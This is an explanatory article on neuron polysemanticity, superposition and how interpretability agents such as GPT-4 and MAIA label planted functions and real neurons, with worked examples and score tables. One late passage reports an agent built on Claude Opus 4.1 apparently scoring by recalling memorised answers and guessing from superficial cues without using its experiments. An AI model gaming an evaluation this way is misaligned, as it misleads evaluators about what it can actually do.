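# Polysemanticity and superposition: why labelling planted functions differs from labelling real neurons

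## What are planted functions, polysemantic neurons and superposition?

Polysemanticity is the tendency of a single neuron in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Polysemanticity and superposition make neurons harder for AI systems to describe automatically. Researchers often test such systems on planted functions, which are artificial stand-ins for neurons, with behaviour the testers wrote themselves. A planted function usually has a single clean meaning, which a real neuron may lack.

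### Neurons, activations and labels

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation on that input. In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). Some networks use functions that can output negative numbers, and a neuron's positive and negative activations may then occur on quite different inputs. Each sign is called a pole of the neuron, and each pole may need its own explanation.

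Labelling a neuron means writing a short description of what makes it active. Researchers usually collect exemplars, which are the inputs in a large dataset that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If the exemplars show buses, lorries and motorways, the label might be "road transport". A common property that a person can name like this is a concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, then check the descriptions. Labelling is the second step, so labelling neurons assumes that neurons are sensible parts to describe.

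At first, people described neurons by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Polysemanticity is only one possible cause of such low scores. An interpretability agent is a language model that investigates a neuron more actively. It chooses its own inputs, observes how the neuron responds, revises its guess and finally returns a label.

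### Why researchers plant functions

Checking a neuron's label is harder than writing one. Training set the neuron's weights, so nobody chose its meaning and there is no known correct description to compare the label with. A label may fit every exemplar and still be wrong about untested inputs. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) named this lack of known descriptions as one reason testing of interpretability methods had stayed limited and improvised. They wrote functions with known descriptions and tested whether various methods could recover those descriptions. A collection of planted functions on which researchers score explanation methods is called a testbed.

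One of the functions in FIND has the concept "plants and botany". The agent submits a word and receives a number between 0 and 1. "Garden" and "tree" should return high values and "car" a low one. The testers instruct a language model to answer whether the word goes with the concept, and the number is the probability the model gives to answering yes. The agent sees only the words it submits and the numbers it receives, much as it would with a real neuron.

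Most functions of this type have a single concept. Others have two, such as "time and duration" and "winter sports", and return a high value for a word associated with either. Schwettmann and colleagues included the pairs to mimic neurons that respond to more than one concept.

### The neuron for cats and cars

Researchers had seen such neurons in image classifiers years earlier. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons as the source of the earliest example its authors could find. It credits a 2017 article, *Feature Visualization*, with popularising the idea through a neuron that responded to animal faces and to car bodies.

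The standard account of that neuron comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. It sits in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and its catalogue number is 4e:55. It responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. An obvious suspicion is that these share something, perhaps a roundish shape with two bright spots. Olah and colleagues rejected that. They relied on feature visualization, a technique in which a computer adjusts an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, so that whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron was detecting separate things with no subtle common property. (Researchers returned to this neuron in 2026 and read it differently.)

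A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it responds to only one. The distinct groups of inputs for which a neuron fires are its modes, and according to the 2020 account, 4e:55 has three. A neuron can have several modes without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has neurons that fire for both left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which the network detects along two separate pathways and then joins. These neurons have two modes but respond to a single concept, "dog head".

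Calling a neuron polysemantic therefore depends on a person's judgement that the things it responds to are unrelated. A comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates how that judgement can go wrong. In its example, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studies a part of a network that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. It becomes more active when a system warms up and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher declares it polysemantic, although it tracks one quantity in both cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition. Two distinct concepts must each make the neuron strongly active, and altering those activations must change the network's behaviour with regard to both concepts, which exemplars alone cannot establish.

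Polysemantic neurons also hinder the next step, tracing how neurons affect one another. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine individually.

### From neurons to directions

*Zoom In* also describes a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no clean car detector and instead spreads the information "car" over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty in telling them apart cannot explain the later mixture. Olah and colleagues suggested that the mixture saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two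 seldom appear at the same place in a picture. They named this arrangement superposition.

The activations of a layer with two neurons are two numbers, which define a point in a plane. With a thousand neurons, they define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that represents one property of the input, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A neuron is monosemantic when one feature's direction runs along the neuron's own axis and no other feature's direction has a component along it.

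Features represented as directions at right angles do not affect each other, but a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Some of the directions must then overlap, so when one feature is active, the network's activations look slightly as if others were active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

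### Three features in two neurons

The smallest instructive case has two neurons and three features, whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is what the feature contributes to neuron 1, the second what it contributes to neuron 2. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, none of them negative, the activations are

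neuron 1 = f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃

neuron 2 = 0.87f₂ − 0.87f₃

Neuron 1 responds to all three features. Neuron 2 does not respond to feature 1, but its activation is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so a person who looked only at its highest activations would find feature 2 and miss feature 3.

We can read the features back by computing the dot product of each feature's direction with the point that the two activations define, then applying a ReLU to each result. The dot product is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the point is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with feature 2's own direction is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and with each of the other directions it is −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving 0, 1, 0, which are exactly the original feature strengths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026),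 in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that this works for a single active feature of any strength.

| Active features (strength 1) | Neurons 1 and 2 | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
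| 2 and 3 | −1, 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| all three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at once, each subtracts half of its own strength from the other's readout, so two equally strong features both come back at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the readout. Neuron 2 is awkward to study because, as the row for features 2 and 3 shows, its activation is zero on an input that contains both of the features it responds to.

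*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works through the same three directions as red, green and blue. With at most two colours present, the point still determines the colour uniquely, so no information is lost and the shrinkage comes only from the simple readout. With all three present, information is lost. A salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue lands on the same point as a dark red of strength one-third, so no decoding method can tell them apart.

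### Why rare features make it a good bargain

Instead of overlapping the features, a network could give each neuron one feature and drop the third. Which is better depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each is either absent (0) or present (1), independently of the others, with probability *p*. Dropping feature 3 causes a squared error of 1 whenever that feature is present, or *p* on average. The triangle causes no error when one feature is present, an error of 0.5 when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If each feature occurs once in a hundred inputs, the average error is about 0.00015 for the triangle and 0.01 for dropping a feature, so the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller. This advantage disappears once *p* reaches about 0.46. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two features that share one neuron by pointing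 in opposite directions. The average error is 2*p*² if the features share the neuron and *p* if one is dropped.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, because nothing removed the interference.

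The interference in these examples is severe because the spaces are so small. For *d* features in *m* neurons, with all directions of length 1, the largest overlap between any two directions is at least √((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))), known as the Welch bound. For three features in two neurons this gives 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons it gives 0.03. A wide layer therefore has room for many more features than neurons with little interference, provided that few of them are active together. It is unsettled whether large networks use this room. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

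### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it that concerns a whole layer. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes both neurons respond to both features. Yet the directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than neurons, and the dot products recover both features exactly even when they occur together.

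Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) describes an "incidental" form that arises even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, which may happen to tie two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both ties. For example, if 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs would share one, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused. Lecomte and colleagues present this as an addition to the superposition account, and one network may well contain both kinds of polysemantic neuron.

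An agent that examines a single neuron cannot tell incidental polysemanticity from superposition, because in both cases it finds several modes and has to describe them. In the incidental case, there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but training did not produce that arrangement. Under superposition there are too few neurons, so anyone who wants parts with one meaning each has to look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature with its own activation on every input, so an agent can label it just as it would label a neuron.

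## What do the planted testbeds contain, and how well do agents describe it?

The first sets of planted functions were small. Schwettmann and colleagues count 19 synthetic neuron puzzles in OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2 and 54 topics in Singh and colleagues' *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, published the same year. FIND is much larger, with 2,275 functions. A thousand are numerical formulas, such as a sine wave with added noise, and another thousand alter strings of letters, for instance by reversing them. These 2,000 functions are exercises in reverse engineering more than imitations of a neuron with a meaning.

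The remaining 275 functions deal with word meanings. Schwettmann and colleagues call 75 of them relation functions. These apply a factual rule, such as returning a country's capital, often with an exception for one region. The other 200 are entity functions, which rate how closely a word is associated with a concept. Labelling them is the part of FIND most like labelling a neuron. Of the entity functions, 140 have one concept and 60 have two.

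### How a word gets its activation

The concepts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some are broad, such as "food and eating", and others are as narrow as "lighthouses" or "The Walt Disney Company". The language model that stands in for the neuron is Vicuna-13B, a freely available model from 2023, and its instruction is to return 1 for a related word and 0 otherwise. Like other language models, Vicuna computes a score, called a logit, for each token it might write next. The testers take the exponentials of the logits for "1" and "0", call them p₁ and p₀, and send the agent the value

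s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

The value of *s* depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, *s* is 0.5. If the logit for "1" is higher by 2, *s* is 0.88, and if it is lower by 3, *s* is 0.05. The function therefore gives graded answers even though the instruction is to answer yes or no. For the concept "road transport", it returned 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.0004 for "boat".

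To check that Vicuna followed the instruction, Schwettmann and colleagues had people list ten related words for each of the 140 concepts. Vicuna's values averaged 0.85 for these words and 0.08 for ten distractors per concept, drawn from the lists for other concepts.

Some functions match their descriptions much less closely than average. The one for "hiking" averages only 0.38 on its own related words, and the one for "proteins" 0.40. The function for "linguistics" averages 0.46 on words from other lists. The worst case is the function for an abstract concept, "the relationship of an element to its class", which averages 0.89 on related words and 0.71 on unrelated ones. The official description of a planted function is what the testers asked Vicuna to detect, which can differ from what Vicuna detects. An agent that accurately described the behaviour of the "linguistics" function might describe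 something broader than linguistics and lose marks for it.

For each two-concept function, FIND samples two of the 140 concepts, such as "winter sports" and "plants and botany". These functions make up 30% of the entity functions, so FIND tests whether an agent can find more than one meaning. The test is simple, because no function has three concepts and the instruction treats both concepts equally.

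The agent's prompt encourages it to try many words, common and obscure, concrete and abstract. But it also includes a request for a simple description that explains most of the function's behaviour, and asking for simplicity may discourage an agent from adding an unrelated second concept.

### GPT-4's scores

Schwettmann and colleagues score a description by testing whether it helps a reader predict the function. An evaluator model receives the agent's description and three words, and must pick the one word that belongs to the function's concept. For a function whose concept is Greek mythology, the words might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function has ten such tests, and guessing gives a score of about 0.33. The evaluator is a version of Vicuna that the researchers trained for this task. Given the official descriptions of the entity functions, it picked the right word 98% of the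 time. On a sample of functions, its scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.90 with those of human judges.

The testers ran each agent in two ways. The agent either had to think of every word it tried, or started from ten words the testers supplied, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and could then try more. They also had GPT-4 write a description from only those ten words and their values, without running any experiments.

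| Model | Own words only | Ten supplied words, then experiments | Ten supplied words, no experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.58 | – |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.62 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A score of 0.56 is weaker than it looks, because guessing alone would score a third. If each description either made the right word obvious or left the evaluator guessing, 0.56 would mean that about a third of GPT-4's descriptions were useful, and 0.89 would mean that about five in six were. The two Llama-2 models scored no better than chance on their own because they often invented the function's outputs instead of running it.

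The supplied words account for all of GPT-4's improvement, since with them it scored 0.89 whether or not it ran experiments. GPT-3.5 did almost as well. Naming a concept is evidently easy for these models once they have two words that belong to it. Experiments did help on relation functions, where GPT-4 had to work out a rule. It scored 0.74 from supplied examples alone, 0.78 with its own inputs and 0.92 with both.

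### A search that starts with "apple" and "dog"

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that narrow search limits the agents. The agents tend to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", none of which is likely to reveal a function for "Judaism and the Jewish people". If every value comes back near zero, the agent learns very little about where to look next.

GPT-4's investigation of the "road transport" function shows a search going well. It first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and the function happened to respond to "car". It then tried 19 more words in three batches. The first batch still included "love", "hate" and "happiness", but of the 13 words in the last two, only "lion" and "television" were unrelated to transport. GPT-4 concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is close to the official answer. But if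 the function had also responded to winter sports, none of the 25 words would have revealed it.

A rough calculation suggests how much harder a second concept makes the search. Suppose each word an agent tries has a 2% chance of belonging to any particular concept. With 25 words, the agent has about a 40% chance of hitting the concept of a single-concept function. On a two-concept function, it has a 64% chance of hitting at least one concept but only a 15% chance of hitting both, so in nearly half of all attempts it would find exactly one. The 2% is invented, and a real agent changes its words as it learns. However, in the "road transport" case GPT-4 moved towards words like the one that had worked, which would make a second concept harder to find.

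It is hard to tell how much worse GPT-4 did on the 60 two-concept functions. Schwettmann and colleagues plot its scores by subcategory in a chart and write that complex functions are usually harder than simple ones, but their text gives no separate figures for one and two concepts. A label that names only one of two concepts scores roughly two-thirds. If all 200 functions count equally, perfect descriptions of the 140 single-concept functions and descriptions of just one concept for each of the 60 pairs would therefore average about 0.90. GPT-4's score with supplied words was 0.89. The closeness may well be a coincidence, but GPT-4 could have missed a concept in every pair and still scored 0.89.

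GPT-4 scored slightly higher on relation functions with an exception than on the plain versions, although it almost never discovered the exception. This is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the chart.

### Planted neurons that look at pictures

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, moves from words to images. It introduces an agent called MAIA and a set of planted vision neurons on which to test it. MAIA combines GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with a library of tools that it uses by writing short Python programs. One tool returns the 15 photographs in the ImageNet dataset that activate the neuron most. Others generate an image from a text prompt or edit an existing one, so MAIA can replace a dog's bow tie with a plain collar and check whether the activation falls.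 MAIA can also ask a separate instance of GPT-4V, which is not given the earlier experiments, to describe what several images have in common. It finishes by writing a longer description and a short label.

MAIA therefore begins with a way to get exemplars, which FIND's agents lacked. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the value of this by removing tools. MAIA did best when it started from exemplars and checked its ideas with generated images, and worse when it could only look at exemplars or only generate images.

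The planted neurons use two existing vision programs. Grounded DINO draws a box around whatever a text prompt names, and SAM traces the outline of the object inside the box. To plant a neuron for stripes, the testers give Grounded DINO the word "stripes". The neuron then returns the image with the striped region highlighted, and its activation is Grounded DINO's confidence that stripes are present. As exemplars, the testers took the 15 images from a large captioned set that activated each planted neuron most. The concepts come from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for neurons in seven real vision networks, so they resemble what people have found in real neurons.

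| Type of planted neuron | Number listed | Activation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 45 | confidence that the concept is present | stripes; pizza; tail |
| Either of two concepts | 24 | confidence for the concept present, or the mean if both are | dog or car; fire or fur |
| One concept in the presence of another | 19 | confidence for the main concept, if the other is also there | dog with leash; fish with water |

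Rott Shaham and colleagues give the total as 85, but their list has 88 entries. Single-concept functions are the largest group, as in FIND, but make up only about half here.

The conditional neurons have no equivalent among FIND's entity functions. The label "dog" would be too broad for the neuron that responds to dogs only when a leash is present. Exemplars alone may not reveal this, since leashes could just be common in photographs of dogs. An agent can find out by testing the neuron on a generated image of a dog without a leash.

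Rott Shaham and colleagues call the 24 either-or neurons polysemantic, but some of them pair closely related concepts, such as "truck or train", "dog or horse" and "red or purple". A single phrase such as "large land vehicles" would nearly cover the first pair. Pairs such as "stairs or fruit" and "firework or whisker" better imitate the neuron for cats and cars. Fewer than 24 of the planted neurons therefore test an agent on unrelated concepts.

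The planted neuron also combines two concepts differently from a real neuron. If the detector is 0.9 confident of a dog and 0.5 confident of a car, the planted neuron returns 0.7, which is less than it would return for the dog alone. A real neuron sums its weighted inputs, so two concepts that each raise its activation would ordinarily raise it further together.

The detector also limits which concepts the testers can plant. It works for simple things with a name, and the testers checked by hand that it could find every concept on the list. They note that it cannot imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres. The second omission matters because a person who saw only the flowers and tyres might mistake such a neuron for a polysemantic one, and an agent has to be able to tell the difference.

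### MAIA, MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's labels with labels from MILAN and from human experts. MILAN is a 2022 model that describes a neuron's exemplars without running experiments. The experts were eight interpretability researchers, who used the same tools as MAIA to label a quarter of the neurons. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, but up to 39 for difficult ones.

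For each planted neuron, online workers saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the one that matched the label better. For the concept "tail", the choice might be between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and the human experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53%.

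The last result is best read as a tie. Ten workers judged each comparison, and a quarter of the planted neurons is about 21, which makes some 210 judgements. Chance alone could shift a percentage based on so few by about seven points either way. (The paper prints an interval of a tenth of a point, which looks far too narrow for that number of judgements.)

These percentages also differ from FIND's scores because they measure which of two descriptions workers chose when they had to pick one. MAIA could therefore win a comparison with a label that names only one of two planted concepts. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report the results by type of neuron in their text, so MAIA's 73% could include a large advantage on single-concept neurons and a small one on either-or neurons, or the reverse.

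### The same agent on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three trained vision networks. ResNet-152 sorts photographs into categories, DINO learned from images without labels, and the CLIP network learned to match images with text. These neurons have no true labels, so the researchers measured whether a label could predict a neuron's activations.

For each label from MAIA, MILAN and, where available, a human expert, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for images that should not. For "intricate masks", the first set might include a Venetian mask and the second a red bus. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose, from the pooled prompts, the seven that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator made the images, and researchers recorded the neuron's activation on each. If a label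 is good, the neuron's average activation should be high on the images that fit it and low on the others.

The table shows an early or middle layer and a late layer from each network. Each cell gives the average activation on matching images, then on neutral ones. The scale differs between layers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Network and layer | Units | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
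|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 15 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 30 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |
| DINO, layer 5 | 20 | 0.85 / 1.01 | 1.33 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| DINO, layer 9 | 25 | 3.50 / −1.15 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 8.64 / −1.06 |
| CLIP, block 1 | 10 | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 40 | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

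In the late layers, all three kinds of label are informative. MAIA's labels are clearly better than MILAN's and close to the experts' in CLIP, but the experts' labels are clearly better than MAIA's in DINO's layer 9. Averaged over all 100 units, the activation on matching images rises from 2.99 with MILAN's labels to 3.50 with MAIA's in ResNet-152, from 1.03 to 1.93 in DINO and from 2.79 to 3.41 in CLIP.

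The late layers raise those averages considerably. In the first block of ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's label activated the neurons barely more than images chosen not to match, and images that matched the experts' labels activated them less. The experts did no better in the first block of CLIP. One likely reason is that early neurons tend to respond to edges and textures, which are hard to describe in a phrase and then reproduce in a generated picture. Such responses are also among the behaviours that the testers could not plant, so tests on the planted neurons could not have revealed this failure.

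DINO's layer 11 is unusual because even the images that matched the labels produced a negative average activation, −1.41 for MAIA's labels and −0.61 for the experts' labels. MAIA's exemplar tool returns only the images with the highest activations, so the agent never sees which images produce a neuron's most negative activations.

Some of MAIA's errors came from its tools. The image generator sometimes attached a property to the wrong object, and the editor handled unusual changes poorly, such as replacing a person with a vase. When the testers switched to DALL-E 3, a better generator, the average activation on matching images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for a subset of ResNet-152's units and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP's, though it fell slightly for DINO's.

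When MAIA generated an image that activated the neuron more than any exemplar, it also sometimes stopped experimenting and described only that image. In one case, it generated an underwater scene with a high activation and returned a label about underwater scenes without testing anything else. Better tools would not fix this behaviour, which Rott Shaham and colleagues call confirmation bias. Like the narrowing search in FIND, it keeps the agent from looking for a second concept.

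### Agents since 2024

GPT-4 and GPT-4V are now old, and no agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on FIND's entity functions or MAIA's planted neurons, though researchers have continued to use MAIA on real networks. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes running it with the later GPT-4o on 100 neurons in each of two vision networks. The runs cost about $65 for one network and $116 for the other, and the first attempt produced no description for roughly 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second. The smaller open models the researchers tried could not write working code for the tools. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) had used MAIA with locally run vision-language models, a shortened prompt and a limit of 25 rounds to label concepts and SAE features that a network had learned.

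Current models would very probably beat the old scores. *Unsatz* (2026) tests whether agents can make scientific discoveries in 80 artificial worlds without being told what form the answer takes. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while no other agent solved more than 24. Agents built on DeepSeek and Kimi models solved about a third as many worlds as GPT-6 Astra, though they used about 90% of their budgets and it used 93%, so effort did not explain the difference. If the same holds for planted functions, newer agents would do better because they choose better words to try, which is where GPT-4 fell short.

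However, a new model might score highly by recalling or guessing the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examined an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, whose explanations of network components seemed to agree well with those of human researchers. The model showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial cues without using its experiments. FIND's list of 140 concepts has been public since 2023, so it may be in a new model's training data. Testers could guard against this by planting new concepts, which takes little more than changing the words in Vicuna's instruction.

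## How many concepts does a real neuron respond to?

Testers decide how many concepts a planted function has, but researchers have to find out how many a real neuron responds to, and in late 2026 they disagreed about the answer. Between 2020 and 2023, much of the field came to believe that neurons commonly respond to many unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish that belief but gave it up in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in a large language model have one main job. A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once.

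### Phrases that share a neuron

Much of the direct evidence for the older view comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, from a network's activations. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. The number it needs for an accurate prediction suggests whether one neuron represents the property by itself or the property is spread over several. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

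Some of the probes looked for compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. Many individual neurons seemed to detect one of these phrases almost perfectly, for example by firing for "prime factors" but not for other phrases containing "prime" or "factors". The researchers then recorded the same neurons on a much larger body of text and found that they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". This isn't apparent from its exemplars. In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

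A network can still get a clear signal from such neurons by adding their activations together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any given point in a text, so no two are active together.

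The weights gave further evidence. In toy models, neurons in superposition tend to have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant that keeps a neuron inactive unless its inputs outweigh it. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of each model's layers. The older view is most convincing for these early layers, because a model has to recognise far more phrases than an early layer has neurons, and the neurons there do respond to many phrases.

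In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to a single concept, usually a general one such as French text or a particular programming language. One neuron fired on the word "return" only when the surrounding code was in Go. When the researchers set such a neuron's activation to zero, the model became worse at predicting text of the relevant type, but its performance on other text hardly changed.

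Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proven that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample could easily miss a rare second concept. Another neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at identifying the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they barely affected the score.

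Other work from 2023 was less encouraging about neurons as a whole. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer language model, the median score was 0 out of 14, and that the automated explanations he had helped OpenAI produce made sense of only about 1.7% of neurons by the most generous measure. For the image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that single neurons are a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The older view, that each neuron contributes to several features depending on the context, was still a working assumption at Anthropic in August 2026, in Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026).

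### Cammarata's count

Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Poles with one main job often have small related offshoots. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He also warns that the figures depend on several choices, such as how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations makes it appear to respond to more concepts. The auditing tool also affects the results. It used only the preceding text, so some of the same neuron's activations seemed unrelated to the ship until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat". When he examined small samples more closely and considered only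 strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He attaches little importance to a single score, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

His main claim is about why things share a neuron, more than how many do. He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to respond to things that resemble what it already detects, and then to things that resemble those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy" but lacks the letters "iy". Each step makes sense, but a person who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would find nothing in common and call the neuron polysemantic.

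Under superposition, two features can share neurons simply because they seldom occur together, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts gives little clue to the others. If the concepts instead arose through recursive generalization, each is close to another, and an agent that has found "diy" has a good idea where to look next. In FIND, GPT-4 tends to try words similar to the last one that worked. This hinders it when testers have paired two concepts at random, but it would be a sensible strategy on a neuron formed by recursive generalization.

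The two accounts also differ about what happens when a network runs short of neurons. Cammarata trained modernised versions of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. The modern design also made 99–100% of neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network, with no change to the model's size or training data.

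*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article by the Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, and all 10 were readable. One replaced ten earlier neurons that each detected curves at a different angle. However, curves are common in photographs, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that were always active did not overlap. Ten readable neurons for common shapes are therefore compatible with superposition among rarer features.

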